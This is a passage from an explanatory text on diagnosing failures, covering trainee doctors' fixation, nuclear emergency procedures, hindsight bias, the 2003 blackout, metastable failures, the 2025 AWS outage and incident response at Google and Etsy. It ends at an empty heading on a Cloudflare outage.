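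The adaptive trainees carried out more than twice as many treatment steps per diagnosis as those who jumped between diagnoses. This does not prove that more steps would have helped the others reach the right diagnosis, because Rudolph used this same behaviour to describe the groups. More skilled trainees may also have both known more steps and made better diagnoses.

Acting on a hypothesis can still help to test it, because many treatments in acute medicine are also tests. If the doctor can pass something down the breathing tube, for example, the tube probably isn't blocked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trainee puts the probability of asthma at 60% and of a blocked tube at 40%. An asthma drug improves the patient's oxygen in 80% of asthma cases but only 10% of blocked tubes. If the trainee gives the drug and the oxygen does not improve, the probability of asthma falls from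 60% to 25%. A trainee who moves on before seeing the result learns nothing from giving the drug.

Morrison and colleagues built this into their model by linking three processes. The simulated doctor takes action steps, which use time and produce evidence. The doctor interprets that evidence and adjusts the plausibility of the leading diagnosis. Meanwhile, an alternative gains plausibility as long as the patient's problem persists. If the alternative overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor adopts it and starts its action steps from the beginning. The model also assumes that the doctor gives less weight to new evidence when a diagnosis seems more plausible, so belief in a diagnosis tends to reinforce itself.

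The main simulations gave the doctor three wrong diagnoses, then the right one, then more wrong ones. With moderate self-reinforcement, the doctor held each wrong diagnosis long enough to collect evidence against it, dropped it, and kept the right one. With strong self-reinforcement, the doctor never gave up the first diagnosis. With weak self-reinforcement, the doctor quickly rejected every diagnosis, including the right one, which an alternative overtook before the supporting evidence had built up. When Morrison and colleagues varied the time needed for action steps from 1 to 16 minutes in the weak case, only the faster doctors kept the right diagnosis.

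Some confirmation bias was useful in the model because it kept the doctor on a diagnosis long enough to test it. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), the published version of the research, presents this as one of its three main insights. Training people to avoid fixation could therefore make more of them jump between diagnoses, though the study did not test such training.

Morrison and colleagues adjusted the model until it reproduced Rudolph's patterns, so the match is weak evidence that the trainees really thought this way. They acknowledge that other settings could produce the same behaviour. Fixation, for instance, also appears if the doctor is slow to generate new hypotheses. The model also assumes that acting on a diagnosis always produces supporting evidence if it is correct and contrary evidence if it is wrong. But in the bypass case, opening the valve set off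 a misleading alarm. Testing a diagnosis can also be dangerous, as when firefighters enter a burning building to check their assessment of it.

### Protecting the reactor without a diagnosis

The nuclear industry took a different approach, trying to make operators' first actions depend less on a correct diagnosis. A procedure written for a particular accident is useful only if the crew recognises that accident. After 1979 American plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms and on the functions that keep the reactor safe, such as removing heat from the core. If the steam generators have lost their feedwater, the crew works through ways of restoring it, whatever caused the loss. When an emergency shuts the reactor down, operators follow the procedures step by step. The steps specify which readings to check, how to interpret them and which controls to use.

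Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether operators need only read and follow procedures to handle an emergency, in a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission titled *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They ran different versions of two difficult emergencies on training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews took part at each plant, giving 38 cases to analyse. They videotaped the crews and looked for actions that no step in the procedures called for, such as checking a reading to test an explanation.

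In one emergency, coolant leaked from the reactor into the system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. In the first plant's version, the procedures included a step to identify and isolate the leak but did not explain how. The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the rules for moving between procedures did not always lead crews to it, and it did not cover a further leak into another cooling system. Most crews consulted diagrams and alarm printouts, looked for the leaks themselves and tried to isolate them. They had to do this while working through the procedures, because they considered it urgent to cool and depressurise the plant.

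The other emergency began with a complete loss of feedwater. Following the procedure, the crews opened and closed the pressuriser's relief valve, which then leaked. The procedures did not help them find the leak. Their efforts to restore feedwater were also cooling the reactor's primary circuit, which lowers the pressure and the pressuriser level just as a small leak does. The crews could therefore plausibly attribute the early signs of the leak to their own actions. Later signs, such as a steam bubble in the reactor vessel, did not fit that explanation. Most crews eventually identified the leak, but two that had to decide whether to start emergency water injection at first attributed the symptoms to cooling and decided against it.

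Under the rules, crews who restored the feedwater had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut off the feedwater again. Most crews recognised this and did not follow those steps. Guidelines from 1983 for Westinghouse reactors had allowed for such cases, stating that "some judgment is required by the operator". Crews did less well in the version where the feedwater never came back. A caution in the procedure allowed them to start emergency injection if conditions got worse, but most did not realise that the decision was theirs. The majority waited until conditions were bad enough to meet a more explicit criterion.

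In every scenario, at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues had designed the scenarios to be hard, so this figure does not estimate how often crews would fail in real emergencies. But the study shows that crews may still need to work out what is wrong even when they have detailed procedures. Roth and colleagues accepted that the procedures had greatly reduced the need to improvise a diagnosis and response, but they wanted training and displays to support the judgements crews still had to make.

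Having a procedure for each problem is not enough to know how to handle several at once. Woods and colleagues describe a 1993 flight-simulator study by Fischer and colleagues in which written procedures covered all the problems the crews faced. The better crews noticed how the problems affected one another and prepared for what would come next, while the weaker crews simplified the situation and were more likely to run out of time.

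### Judging missed signals afterwards

*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see earlier signs as clearer than they were once the outcome is known, can make the answers in these cases seem obvious. Woods and Cook review the experiments on it in *Perspectives on Human Error*. In 1975 Fischhoff asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes of social and historical events had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred and asked them to ignore it. They still gave that outcome a higher probability than people who had not been told. Later work found the same effect even in people who had been warned about it. Other experiments showed that people overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they knew themselves.

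A related effect, outcome bias, is judging a decision by how things turned out. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had anaesthesiologists rate the care in written cases, some of which differed only in whether the outcome was bad or neutral. The raters consistently considered the same care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

This problem affects statistics on error as well as individual reviews. Cook and Woods cite surveys that attribute between 70% and 82% of anaesthetic incidents to people, and point out that reviewers rarely look for human error unless something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Woods and Cook recommend asking instead what the people involved knew, what they were attending to and which goals they were trying to balance. In this view, which they call local rationality, a decision can make sense given what someone knew and still be mistaken.

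Some people who missed a signal may have acted unreasonably, even if hindsight bias affects how we judge them. The anaesthesiologists' ratings changed with the outcome, but that alone does not show which rating was right, and care that led to a neutral outcome may also have been poor. A better standard is what comparable people do with the same evidence when none of them knows the answer, which simulators can test. Only seven of Rudolph's 39 trainees solved the breathing problem, so failing to solve it is weak evidence that a trainee was less competent than the others. But if nine out of ten crews find a leak, the signs were evidently usable, and it is fair to ask what went wrong in the crew that missed it.

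The bias also does not excuse leaving a misleading device in use. Woods and Cook recall that investigators in 1947 had blamed pilots for a series of military air crashes, until Fitts and Jones showed that the design of the instruments and controls made certain mistakes predictable. The remedy was to change the design. In the bypass case, the physicians had little reason to suspect a controller that was switched off. Once the hospital and the manufacturer knew that it could still deliver a drug, they could no longer claim that a second overdose was unforeseeable.

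## How software failures spread differently from physical ones, 2003 to 2025

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people in Ontario and the northern United States. It was a *cascade*, a failure in which the loss of one part causes others to fail. Protective switches disconnected power lines in Ohio one after another, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The lines' operators did not notice for about 40 minutes because a software fault had silently stopped their alarms.

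### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how alarms stopped reaching the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server that ran the program failed. The system automatically moved the server's programs to a backup machine with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and had restarted the first server by 15:08. Its startup checks showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, who were still receiving no alarms.

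Meanwhile, the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05:41, Hanna-Juniper at 15:32:03 and Star-South Canton at 15:41:35. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Each had touched a tree that had grown too tall. Their loss overloaded the smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, sixteen of which failed. At 16:05:57 Sammis-Star, the last large line from the southeast, tripped because it was overloaded. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

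FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies, so outsiders often knew more than the control room did. At 14:32 the utility AEP rang about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had received no alarm for it. When AEP rang again at 15:19, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and therefore saw no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed its own correct reading as a fluke. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree short-circuit a line but named the wrong one, and FirstEnergy's screens showed power flowing on the line it named. At 15:56 the control room said "AEP must have lost some major stuff," still thinking the trouble lay elsewhere.

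FirstEnergy's operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. That is reasonable only if the alarms work, because a failed alarm system is silent whether or not there is a fault. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure.

At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, puts the delay at more than 90 minutes and holds the operators partly responsible for not noticing that new alarms had stopped. One operator's log does record the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later.

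GE Energy (2004), which supplied the system, objected to news reports that its software had caused the blackout and said that accurate information had remained available. The failed alarms did not overload any line. But the task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout. That was about an eighth of the power FirstEnergy was supplying at 15:00, and nobody would cut that much without knowing there was an emergency.

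### Two cascades in numbers

Suppose five identical power lines, each with a limit of 95 units, share a load of 400, so each carries 80. One line touches a tree and trips. The other four must now carry 100 each, which is over the limit, so they trip too. Someone who counted symptoms would blame excessive demand, because four of the five lines tripped on overload, but demand never changed and only the first line's record shows a short circuit.

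Cutting demand by 20 units before the four lines trip would keep each of them at 95. If one more line trips before anyone acts, the remaining three can carry only 285 units, and the operators have to cut demand by 115. The required cut in Ohio also grew rapidly as the lines failed, according to the task force.

Suppose a software service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If it stalls for a few seconds, every waiting request times out, and the programs that sent them stop waiting and try again. Each program tries three times in all, so 2,100 requests a second now arrive. The service handles them in order, and by the time it reaches one, the sender has usually stopped waiting, so most of the work is wasted. The retries keep the service overloaded even after the stall ends.

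The service recovers only when three times the demand fits within its capacity, so demand has to fall below about 333 requests a second, less than half the normal level. Once requests succeed at the first attempt again, demand can safely return to 700. At any demand between 333 and 1,000, the service can be either healthy or collapsed, depending on what happened earlier. Turning off the retries would end the collapse, but doubling the capacity to 2,000 would not.

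A *metastable failure* is an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this class of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, after reviewing a decade of experience with very large systems. They found that such failures had caused outages lasting from minutes to hours, and can occur without broken hardware, a bug or a configuration error. The root cause is often a feature that engineers added to make the system faster or more reliable, such as retries. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and studied 22 such failures, at organisations ranging from the largest cloud companies to small firms. Their study shows that the problem is not limited to Facebook, where the first paper's examples came from, but not how common it is, since organisations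 choose which outages to describe in public.

Engineers investigating an outage usually ask what changed. In a metastable failure, the change may be over before the investigation starts, and the measurements show only a busy service with no defective part. Finding the trigger doesn't end the outage. The useful clue is that the service does not recover when the original shock ends, which is how *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes this failure from ordinary overload. If engineers have reversed the suspected cause and the overload persists, they may still have been right about the trigger. They then need to look for a feedback loop that sustains the overload, and to cut the incoming work while they look.

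It would be better to find the loop before a failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and test versions of a service to predict which conditions make the service vulnerable. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple example, and an engineer still has to know which retries and timeouts to include in the model.

### Failures that health checks miss

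A *gray failure* is a partial failure that affects a component's users even though the component passes its health checks. Huang, Guo and colleagues argue in *Gray Failure* (2017), from experience with Microsoft's cloud, that major breakdowns tend to come from these faults rather than from components that stop completely. They call the central feature differential observability, meaning that a problem affects applications but failure detectors may not register it. Their examples, quoted in Colyer's *Gray failure*, include random packet loss, unreliable disk access and severe slowness.

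A monitoring team's dashboard can correctly show no failures while users correctly report a slow website. For example, a network card might lose 1% of packets, the small units in which computers send data. A health check that sends one packet every ten seconds and reports a failure after three losses in a row would report one about once every four months. A web page that needs 200 packets would lose at least one of them in 87% of cases, and each loss would cause a delay while the sender repeats the packet.

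FirstEnergy's restarted server was also a gray failure. The startup checks tested whether the alarm process was running, not whether it was delivering alarms. Sending a test alarm and checking whether it appeared on the operators' screens would have revealed the failure.

Two honest observers can disagree without either being wrong. Their disagreement suggests that the fault lies somewhere between their measurement points. AEP and FirstEnergy disagreed in this way at 14:32, and each eventually resolved the disagreement by discounting AEP's reading.

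### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Its outage of 20 October 2025 began with one empty directory record, and some services that failed later took much longer to recover than the first one. Most of the internal details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and outsiders cannot verify them. Times below are in Pacific time, so the outage begins late on 19 October.

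DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, to get its network addresses. At AWS, one program makes plans that assign addresses to each name. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, apply the plans independently, so losing one copy does not stop the updates.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, and its check was out of date by the time it changed the record for DynamoDB in northern Virginia, so it replaced a new plan with a much older one. Another Enactor had just applied the newest plan everywhere and was deleting very old plans, including the one that had just come back into use. The deletion removed every address from the record and left the automation unable to repair it. A defect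 whose effect depends on the order in which two processes act is called a *race condition*.

| Service in northern Virginia | Main causes of the trouble | Period of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Empty DNS record | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |
| New virtual servers (EC2) | Loss of DynamoDB, then overload and backlogs | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. |
| Load balancers, which spread traffic over servers | Health checks that failed on healthy machines | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. |
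| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Loss of DynamoDB, then load-balancer trouble and too few servers | 11:51 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. |
| Redshift, a data warehouse | Loss of DynamoDB, then inability to replace servers | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |

Engineers identified the DNS record as the source at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the outage began, and had restored it by 2:25. But customers still could not start new virtual servers. AWS's control software holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim it must keep renewing, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. The leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

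AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because the trigger had ended at 2:25. The engineers had no established procedure for it. After several other attempts, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting selected machines to clear their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

During the collapse, customers who requested a new virtual server received an insufficient-capacity error. This was a peripheral symptom. The physical servers were still there, and virtual servers started before the outage kept running on them. Later, because of the engineers' remedy, customers began to receive a different error, for exceeding a request limit.

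Clearing the leases released a backlog of network settings. New servers started before they could communicate, but the load balancers' health-check system put them into service anyway. Some checks failed even though the machines were healthy, the reverse of a gray failure. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing machines and returning them. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic response, and the connection errors stopped.

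By then the DNS record had been correct for seven hours. A DNS failure had started the outage, but knowing that would not have helped a responder who was looking at the load balancers at 7 a.m. Redshift took the longest to recover. It automatically replaces servers when their credentials expire, but no new servers were available, so the replacements got stuck halfway and left customers' data warehouses unusable. AWS staff finished restoring them more than a day after the record went blank.

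The order of the symptoms was also a poor guide to the cause. AWS dates the trouble in its container services, which run packaged applications, from 11:45 p.m., three minutes before the DNS fault, and does not explain why. The difference may only reflect how each team measured the start. But an investigator who began with the earliest symptom would have examined a service that was not at fault.

*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, which monitors networks from outside, describes a disruption of more than 15 hours that affected Slack, Atlassian, Snapchat and others. Those companies' customers experienced a single event, but AWS's engineers had to fix several failures, each in a different way.

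### Speed and distance

Software failures, like physical ones, can have both fast and slow stages, so software does not always fail faster. Physical cascades have slow stages because metal takes time to heat up and sag. One Ohio line carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree, and the Sammis-Star line tripped two seconds later. In the AWS outage, new connections to DynamoDB failed immediately, while leases expired over a period of hours.

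Delays in physical and software failures have different sources. An engineer can use a power line's load, the temperature and the wind to estimate how long the line will take to sag. In software, people set many of the delays, such as how long a lease lasts or how long a program keeps an old DNS answer. A responder who doesn't know these settings may treat a symptom that appears two hours later as a new incident. Knowing them makes it possible to predict which services will fail next and to test the diagnosis against that prediction.

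Distance is more useful for diagnosing physical failures than software failures. Disturbances on a power grid weaken as they travel, so readings from different places can show roughly where a disturbance began. When the first large surge crossed New York in 2003, it was strongest at the border with the mid-Atlantic grid and weakest at the border with New England, which was not on the path of the redirected power.

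Software failures follow dependencies, which may have little to do with geography. During the AWS outage, Redshift customers in every region lost one way of signing in because their local software relied on a service in northern Virginia. A customer in Frankfurt could have checked the German data centre thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Customers who used a different sign-in method were unaffected, even in the same data centre. To find the fault, responders need a current map of dependencies. These maps are hard to keep complete because even basic services depend on other services and on DNS, as an ACM Queue discussion of cascading delays and retries points out.

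### Identical copies

Engineers protect physical equipment by installing spares, which works when the causes of failure are independent. If two pumps each fail on 1% of days for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average. Two copies of a program have the same defects, so if both receive the same data and something in it crashes the program on 1% of days, both copies fail together on 1% of days. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the program that had brought down the first server, and the program was still stalled.

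The largest example is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs inside the core of the Windows operating system. The company sent out a file that made the software check a 21st input value when the code supplied only 20. The software then read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had affected 8.5 million machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations whose systems had no relevant connection to one another. Each machine crashed because it had received the same file, not because the failure had spread from another machine. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 also began with a faulty file that automation had copied across its network.

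Having different people write versions of a program separately does not guarantee that the versions will fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without cooperating. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases more than one version failed, far more often than independent failures would allow. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people made mistakes on the same inputs. The experiment used students and a single problem, so it does not measure how strongly failures would coincide in other software.

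Simultaneous failure is strong evidence of a shared defect. With the figures above, a double failure on a given day is 100 times as likely from a shared defect as from two unrelated ones. When the primary and the backup fail within minutes of each other, the responder should look first at what they have in common, such as a program, a file, a setting or an input. Switching to another identical copy is unlikely to help and may destroy the last working copy.

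### Damage, restarts and surviving evidence

A physical failure can cause damage that changing settings cannot undo, such as the melted fuel at Three Mile Island. During the 2003 blackout, protective switches saved most equipment from permanent damage by disconnecting it, but some areas still waited four days for power. Software does not wear out or melt, so engineers can often reverse the last change and see whether the symptoms disappear. Testing a theory this way in a power plant would be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

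But software failures can also damage data and stored state. At AWS, the deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that blocked every later DNS plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Restarting is the most common remedy for software failures, and whether it works can help show the cause. Restarting AWS's lease managers worked because it discarded the queue of accumulated work that was causing the problem. Many of the CrowdStrike machines crashed again each time they started, which suggested that the cause was something on the disk that the machine loaded at startup. Staff had to start those machines in a recovery mode and delete the file. FirstEnergy's "warm" restart covered only one server and left the alarms frozen, so whatever kept them frozen had probably survived outside that server's memory. After 15:42, the staff discussed a "cold" restart of the entire system with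 the operators, who considered the grid too precarious to lose the rest of their displays during the restart. A cold restart early the next morning fixed the alarms.

However, a restart erases the evidence in a machine's memory. The alarm fault at FirstEnergy was also a race condition, and according to The Register (2004) it took about eight weeks to find. Engineers searched roughly a million lines of code and could reproduce the failure in a laboratory only by inserting delays while they fed alarms to the program. A race condition may leave no trace except its consequences, since the code is unchanged and usually works when run again. Responders can save a copy of the memory before they restart, but the service stays down while they do.

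The tree contacts were much easier to prove. Investigators found burn marks almost 36 feet up one tree, and electrical recordings with the typical pattern of a short circuit through a tree. But physical evidence can also be lost. Somebody had already removed parts of that tree, and by October little evidence remained of the Hanna-Juniper contact except a stump, some photographs and a witness. FirstEnergy's paper chart recorders provided one of the better records of the computer failure. Their pens had kept drawing the last value they received, and the flat lines later helped confirm when the displays had slowed down. No operator seems to have noticed the lines at the time.

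### Where the contrast breaks down

Software and physical failures can both spread by shifting load. When AWS's health checks removed load-balancing capacity, the remaining machines had to carry all the traffic, and applications failed if too few machines remained. Load shifts the same way in the example of the five power lines. Self-sustaining overload also occurs outside software. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because engineers in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

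Gray failures can also be hardware faults. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that kept working but much more slowly than it should, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power. Physical parts can also fail from a shared cause, as identical programs do. The three Ohio lines that tripped within 36 minutes ran along different routes, but the same company had trimmed the trees under all of them on the same five-year cycle. A risk calculation that assumed the lines fail independently would have made three failures in such a short time seem almost impossible.

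Automatic equipment also determined how fast the physical cascade spread. Relays, which disconnect a line when its voltage and current suggest a short circuit, tripped Sammis-Star and thirteen other important lines. These lines had no short circuit at the time, but a severe overload produces similar readings, so the relays worked as their settings required. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that without these trips each line might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for someone to recognise the problem and cut demand.

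One fault that day spread from a power line to a computer program and then to the people running the grid. At 14:02 a tree brought down a line in southern Ohio, far from Cleveland. The task force found that this had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. But MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, estimated the grid's state with a program whose model still showed the line in service. The measured flows did not match the model, so the program could not find a solution. When an engineer suspected the line at 15:09, an operator mistakenly told him it was working, and he spent another 20 minutes trying to run the program on that assumption. MISO's warning tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. An analyst who traced only the electrical effects would have correctly ruled out the line as a cause of FirstEnergy's overloads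 but missed why MISO gave so little warning of them.

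## How engineers diagnose internet outages, 2012 to 2025

In 1968 firefighters created the Incident Command System, a standard way of assigning roles and communicating during wildfires. Internet companies later adapted it to computer failures, and Google published its version in its reliability handbooks. Google's engineers declare an incident early, put one person in command, restore the service before they look for the cause, and undo the latest change if it might have caused the failure.

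### Declaring an incident and restoring service

Google's *Managing Incidents* treats a problem as an incident if fixing it requires a second team, if customers can see it, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. Declaring an incident too early does little harm, because the team can quickly close it if the problem is trivial. Organising a response after a failure has been growing for hours is much harder. Google reports that managed incidents end sooner, but gives no figures.

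The argument for a single commander comes from an invented story in the same handbook. An engineer, Mary, is reading logs while one data centre after another fails. A colleague who has not spoken to her deploys what he thinks is an improvement, and the remaining servers restart and then crash. Under Google's rules, the commander assigns the roles and only the operations team may change the system. The restriction on changes also makes diagnosis easier, because if two people change a system at once, nobody can tell which change produced the next symptom. Another person records how the system has departed from normal so that engineers can remove temporary fixes later.

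Responders try to restore service before finding the fault because the search may take hours, and users suffer until service returns. Google's *Incident Response* recommends preparing generic mitigations that responders can use before they understand the fault, such as rolling back a recent release or sending traffic away from a region where errors are concentrated. These measures serve the same purpose as the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, but they are not tailored to the fault and can cause further disruption.

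Hochstein, a working reliability engineer, writes in *Dear researchers* (2026) that responders undo changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging to find a permanent fix. His example is an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A program had opened so many connections at once that it ran out of port numbers, which a computer uses to tell connections apart. Engineers made the program choose at random among many local addresses, which gave it more combinations of address and port. They removed this workaround after they found and fixed the cause.

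Engineers can also stop looking for a cause too early when a mitigation works. On 22 May 2017 a Google developer noticed that the company's smart speakers were fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He paused the new software release, which had reached 25% of users. The team blamed a known bug, obtained a higher limit on requests to the servers, and resumed the release. That bug explained only some of the extra traffic. On 31 May speakers began answering commands with error messages, and a second increase in the limit seemed to fix the problem. The release continued, and when it reached all users on 3 June, half of their requests failed.

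A third increase in the limit ended the errors the next day, and the team found the cause only after that. Nobody had declared an incident. Google concluded that the team should have paused the release after the first mitigation until it knew the cause. Raising the limit had removed the symptom while the release kept adding to the load.

### What a rollback shows and what it destroys

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its code or settings. Engineers like it because the earlier version has already worked. Reed's slides *Whispers in Chaos* (2018) include one engineer's explanation that a new patch is riskier than a rollback because the patch may break something elsewhere.

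Choosing which change to undo is harder. If a company makes one change a day, at a random time, the chance that it falls in the five minutes before an unrelated failure is only 1 in 288, so a change just before a failure is a strong lead. But *To Deploy, or Not to Deploy, That is the Question* (DeVita, 2024) reports that engineers at large web services make hundreds or thousands of changes a day. At 1,000 a day, at least one change will fall in those five minutes by coincidence about 97% of the time, so engineers also need to know which changes could have produced the symptom.

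Recovery after a rollback is also weaker evidence than it seems that the change was at fault, because a rollback usually restarts the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latest change has a 50% chance of being at fault. Undoing it restores service in 95% of the cases where it is at fault, and the restart alone restores service in half of the other cases. If the service recovers, the probability that the change was at fault rises only to about 66%. If it does not recover, the probability falls to about 9%, so a failed rollback is stronger evidence than a successful one.

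Like any restart, a rollback erases the evidence in memory. It also removes the conditions that produced the fault, so anyone who wants to study the fault has to reproduce it. Google tells its responders to preserve evidence as well as restore service. They could take one faulty machine out of use, save its memory and logs, and roll back the others. This is practical if the service runs on hundreds of machines, but much less so if it runs on one.

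A recent release is not always the cause of an outage. One Thursday, Google's service for running customers' software in clusters of machines could not create new clusters in Europe. The on-call responder declared an incident within 25 minutes, but the first responders investigated separately for about two hours until a more experienced colleague took command. He compared the time of that day's release with the times of the alerts and ruled the release out.

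Engineers then found that one component appeared to be corrupt. They believed it came from DockerHub, an outside library. Fetching it worked in the United States but failed in Europe. The team spent about an hour rebuilding software so that clusters would fetch the component from Google's own store, until an engineer discovered that the clusters were already doing so. The corrupt copy was in Google's European store. Staff deleted it, ending an outage of 6 hours and 40 minutes. Comparing regions had correctly placed the fault in Europe, but the team had to check where the file was coming from to learn whose copy was corrupt.

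### What engineers did at Etsy

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, studied what eight engineers did during an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, rather than what handbooks recommend. Colyer (2020), in a summary also titled *Trade-offs under pressure*, calls the thesis the first major work on the human and organisational side of such incidents.

Allspaw used process tracing, which reconstructs what each person saw, thought and did as events unfolded. He combined chat transcripts with records of alerts, code changes and the dashboards each engineer had opened. He then interviewed the engineers, using these records to prompt their memories. The records matter because an engineer who knows how an outage ended may misremember what seemed likely earlier, as the experiments on hindsight bias showed.

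At 1:06 p.m. on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, staff began hearing that Etsy's personalised homepage was failing. Shoppers saw a generic list of popular items instead. At 1:18 an engineer noticed that requests for the homepage's sidebar had become much slower, and the team turned the sidebar off. Engineers meanwhile suggested that changes to the network, load balancers or database might have caused the problem. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests for one closed shop. They first suspected the sidebar's featured shops section, but it was loading correctly. At 1:36 they found that the sidebar also displayed an Etsy blog post that linked to the closed shop, which belonged to the employee who had written the post.

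Etsy's software normally cached the responses it received, but not error messages, so every visit to the homepage sent a new request for a shop that no longer existed. Staff withdrew the post and restored the sidebar without its blog section soon after 2 p.m.

Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in the engineers' diagnosis. They first asked what had changed in the software. If no change explained the problem, they looked for anything else that might have contributed. They favoured whichever explanation came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or a past one that had been hard to diagnose. When making fixes, they followed a fourth rule, relying on a colleague's review more than on automated tests. According to *Trade-offs under pressure*, they twice pushed a change through without waiting for the tests to finish.

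Engineers following the first rule look at software releases. At Etsy the relevant changes were a closed shop and a blog post, which would not appear in a list of releases. The rule would have helped more if the engineers had also had a list of recent changes to the site's content. Allspaw designed the study to find the rules, and one outage is too little evidence to show how often each one succeeds.

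### Ideas that teams raise and drop

In March 2017 about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents. Each company presented a *postmortem*, an account written after an incident that covers what happened, its causes and the response. Woods edited the group's report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), which is named after a snowstorm that stranded many of the participants.

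In one case a server became so slow that even listing the files in a directory took minutes. Engineers found nothing unusual in the server itself and switched to a backup, which seemed to work and then slowed down too. The fault was in a separate program that collected log messages and had almost stopped accepting them. The server sent this program an audit record of every command an engineer typed, and each command had to wait while the server tried to send its record, so the engineers' attempts to investigate added to the load. Stopping the log collector unblocked the server, but nobody had considered a cause so far downstream until late in the response.

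In each case presented, the engineers discovered a dependency they had not known about. SNAFUcatchers attribute this to complexity, and use the name Woods' theorem for the general claim that as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. They also describe interventions as experiments that test such a model. But when more people join, somebody has to stop diagnosing to brief them. The companies chose which incidents to present, and staff had contained all of them before a full outage, so the workshop could not compare successful teams with unsuccessful ones.

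In *Approaching Overload*, Grayson (2019) examined four incidents from companies in the same consortium. She coded the chat logs for events, hypotheses, changes in people's understanding, and interventions, then charted when each hypothesis appeared and whether anyone acted on it. In one incident, searches and web pages slowed down before dawn. The engineers tried switching to another group of servers but soon abandoned the idea. After half an hour, some blamed memcache, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network.

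A network engineer, who could see measurements the others could not, dismissed the memcache theory. Backups were filling the link between two data centres. Somebody had changed the backups' destination earlier that week, but the change had no effect until the weekly backup started. One engineer remembered the change only about an hour into the incident. Asking "what changed?" works less well when days separate a change from its effect. The engineers in these cases also tended to favour recent changes, even when the evidence may have supported another cause.

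In another incident, a small share of requests disappeared. Engineers removed some test machines, which did not help. A specialist then removed both a new traffic rule and an old one that was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. The errors stopped, but the team could not agree on why the new rule had reactivated the old one. They would have learned more by removing one rule at a time, though the errors might have continued for longer.

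These charts show that people usefully held several hypotheses at once, and that ideas they had rejected sometimes helped them find better ones. However, the charts include only what people typed, so they miss any cause an engineer considered and dismissed silently. Grayson also did not have the systems' own logs to compare with the chat.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

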